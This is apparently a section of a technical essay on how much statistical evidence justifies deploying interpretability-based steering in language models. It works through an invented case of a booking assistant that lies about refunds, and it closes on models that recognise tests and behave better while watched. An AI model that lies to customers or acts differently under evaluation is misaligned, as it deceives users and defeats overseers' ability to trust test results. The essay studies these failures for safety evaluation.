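Suppose a developer tests an intervention n times and sees no failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use this "rule of three" to report an upper bound on the probability of complications that have not yet occurred.

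| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.16 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how widely the model is used. A service with a million conversations a day and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have 1,000 failures a day.

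The formula assumes independent trials, but test prompts are often variations on a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)·r

where m is the number of prompts in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 templates, ten versions of each and r = 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. If all ten versions always passed or failed together, 300 prompts would be worth only 30. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large.

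The evidence must also make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the card didn't say what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that more recent reports of zero or near-zero results also differ in what they count. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, whereas an Anthropic figure counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times, so a zero would not mean the same thing in both.

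Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to cases like those sampled. Suppose steering works on every English conversation and fails on every Welsh one. A developer who runs 3,000 English trials without a failure can say that the failure rate in English is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if a tenth of conversations in use are in Welsh, the overall failure rate is 10 per cent. More English trials would lower the bound without revealing the Welsh failures.

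Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. A clean result on these sets therefore gives little evidence about side effects on ordinary users. The comparison doesn't show whether the sets resemble real attacks, because the user queries came from ordinary traffic.

A model may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure. A long-established estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If six kinds of failure each occur once in 3,000 test conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is about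 0.2 per cent. This estimate also assumes that the next conversation comes from the same source as the test conversations.

### A decision about a "deception" feature

The numbers in this example are invented. A travel company runs a booking assistant whose prompt contains the refund rules. In 4 per cent of conversations about refunds, the assistant tells a customer that a non-refundable ticket is refundable. To exclude honest mistakes, the developers count this as a lie only if the model states the rule correctly when asked outside a sale.

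One SAE feature has the automatically generated label "deception". The label has a balanced accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for a rule that ignores the label, so the feature is a reasonable candidate for further study.

Before using the feature to flag lies, they check it on held-out conversations. It is active on 164 of 200 lies (82 per cent) and on 12 of 600 honest conversations (2 per cent). In 10,000 refund conversations containing 400 lies, it would catch 328 and raise 192 false alarms, so 63 per cent of its alarms would be right, which is good enough for reviewers to use.

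The developers then steer the model in 500 new conversations in which customers press hard for a refundable ticket.

| Intervention | False refund claims | Broken answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 0% |
| Feature at twice its usual value | 41% | 1% |
| Feature at half its usual value | 22% | 0% |
| Feature at zero | 12% | 1% |
| Feature pushed below zero | 9% | 14% |
| Random active features, with the same disturbance as zeroing (20 sets) | 27% to 32% | 0% to 2% |
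| Instruction to quote the refund rules word for word | 6% | 0% |
| Instruction, with the feature at zero | 4% | 1% |
| Instruction, with this feature and a similar one at zero | 1.6% | 1% |

False claims rise and fall with the feature, and the random controls hardly change them. An auditor could reasonably report that the feature contributes to false refund claims in these conversations. Pushing the feature below zero gains little and breaks many answers, so the developers set it to zero.

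To justify deployment, editing the feature has to improve on the instruction alone, which already works better than the edit alone. Combining the edit with the instruction reduces false claims from 30 to 20 in 500, a difference that could be chance. Also setting a second feature, labelled "misleading claims", to zero reduces them to 8, a clear improvement.

The off-target tests then reveal a problem with another of the assistant's tasks, helping customers who receive suspicious messages that claim to be from the company. With the instruction alone, the model correctly warns the customer in 376 of 400 such conversations. With both features set to zero, it no longer gives 84 of those warnings and gives no new ones. That is a loss of 22 per cent, and the developers had decided in advance to accept at most 1 per cent. The test was large enough to check that limit, because if all 376 warnings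 had remained, the rule of three would have put the loss below 0.8 per cent. The features seem to help the model recognise other people's deception as well as produce its own false claims.

Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. False claims fell by 4.4 percentage points, accuracy on general knowledge by 0.6 and correct warnings by 21, so

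specificity = 4.4 / (4.4 + 0.6 + 21) ≈ 0.17

Without the scam test, the score would have been 4.4/5 = 0.88. The score is only as informative as the choice of control behaviours.

Steering only when the "deception" feature is active would not fix the problem, because the feature is also active in most of the scam conversations. The 600 honest conversations used to test the flag included almost none about scams.

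The developers decide not to deploy the steering. They keep the instruction, and keep the feature as a flag for reviewers in refund conversations. They also do not have to run the 3,000 further test conversations needed to put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the rate of other serious errors.

### How published proposals compare

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by whether its findings lead to useful decisions outside the field. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well it shows that the action helps (validation). The graded standard's requirements for baselines, specificity and realistic settings come largely from their work. However, their criteria are for judging research and don't set a threshold for deploying a result. Orgad and colleagues also value findings that carry over to other models, whereas a developer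 may need a feature to work in only one.

Sharkey and colleagues' list of the field's open problems includes many ways to test a description of a model component, such as whether it predicts the component's activity, explains unusual failures or lets someone build a replacement part. Their most demanding test is whether the description helps achieve an engineering goal better than other methods do, on tasks not chosen to favour it. They rank the evidence by strength but don't specify which uses each level of evidence would justify, or what to do when an intervention fails after deployment.

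Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation: whether attributions match measured effects, how much of the behaviour the components explain, whether findings hold when the seed or wording changes, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. They recommend reporting all five and acknowledge that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis. The limits in the travel company example are also arbitrary, but setting them before the tests at least prevents a developer from adjusting them to fit the results.

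Other proposals concern the claims researchers make about a feature. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the assumptions behind every causal claim, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if they were false. They found no section on such assumptions in ten well-known papers. They report the same for 30 more, but their coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of those papers, so they couldn't tell whether the full texts had such a section. Stating assumptions takes little effort and would have helped the travel company, whose flag relied on the unstated assumption that honest conversations are rarely about deception.

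*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. It finds that none meets all three standards and that SAEs fail on reproducibility. This failure seriously weakens claims about which features a model really has, but it matters less for a developer who uses one fixed SAE and tests each intervention directly.

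### Is the standard too costly?

Barez and colleagues concede that measuring all their dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, and the strictest levels of the graded standard have the same problem. Running the tests that need the fewest resources first, such as a sweep of steering strengths, helps. The travel company's off-target test needed only 400 conversations. Khan and colleagues suggest using a feature's geometry to flag risky candidates before steering, though their predictions were too uneven to replace testing.

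Better test design can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, when the prompts are used to tell a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent. The developer has to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe to know that it is this good, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report the results of such checks.

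*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common, counts them, and extrapolates back to the original model's failure rate. The estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate for 30 of 35 main targets. The examples include coding errors that a simple rule can count, so the method may not work as well for deception.

For very rare and catastrophic failures, no practical number of tests is enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this point to work on software reliability from 1993. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million would take about three million independent trials with no failures. If a single failure would be catastrophic, steering shouldn't be the safeguard against it.

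### Why ask more of steering than of fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune models without testing random controls or a range of strengths. But fine-tuning can also have serious off-target effects, as work on emergent misalignment showed. Most of the requirements for deployed steering, such as off-target tests and realistic settings, make just as much sense for fine-tuning, so developers who skip them have reason to test fine-tuning better.

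Steering still warrants some extra caution. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until its outputs match the desired ones, whereas someone who picks a feature by its label starts without that evidence. Steering can also push activations to values that ordinary text never produces. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt models, rates SAE steering's reliability as mixed and its results as weaker than those of simpler methods. But it rates the method well for fine-grained control and notes that developers can add or remove features without retraining.

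That last advantage is a reason to relax the standard in an emergency. If a deployed model starts doing something dangerous, a developer might reasonably switch on a partly tested intervention for a day, if someone watches the results and can switch it off. Random controls are less important when a developer reports only a feature's measured effects and makes no claim about what the feature means, but they can still show that the intervention may work by damaging the model.

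### Models that behave differently when tested

The most serious difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The failure-rate bound then doesn't apply to real use, because the tests differ from real conversations in a way that affects the result. Kaur argues that extra tests may not help. If the model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, every further trial measures that strategy again. A red-team campaign calibrated on a model that doesn't recognise tests will also seem more reliable than it is.

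Auditors can suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this is also an intervention on a feature, so it needs the same evidence as any other steering in an audit.

Another option is to introduce the intervention gradually in real conversations, starting with low-risk requests and a small share of users. Because these conversations are real, they contain no signs of testing for the model to detect. Barez and colleagues' advice to keep tracking performance on live data fits this approach. However, a gradual rollout exposes some users to failures, and it can miss a model that misbehaves only on a rare signal that hasn't yet appeared.

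If developers have good reason to suspect that a model behaves well only during tests, passing this standard is much weaker evidence and shouldn't persuade them to rely on steering. They would need safeguards that work even if the steering does nothing, such as limits on what the model can access and human approval for dangerous actions. A failure can still justify rejecting an intervention, because a side effect seen in a test is a real effect of the change.
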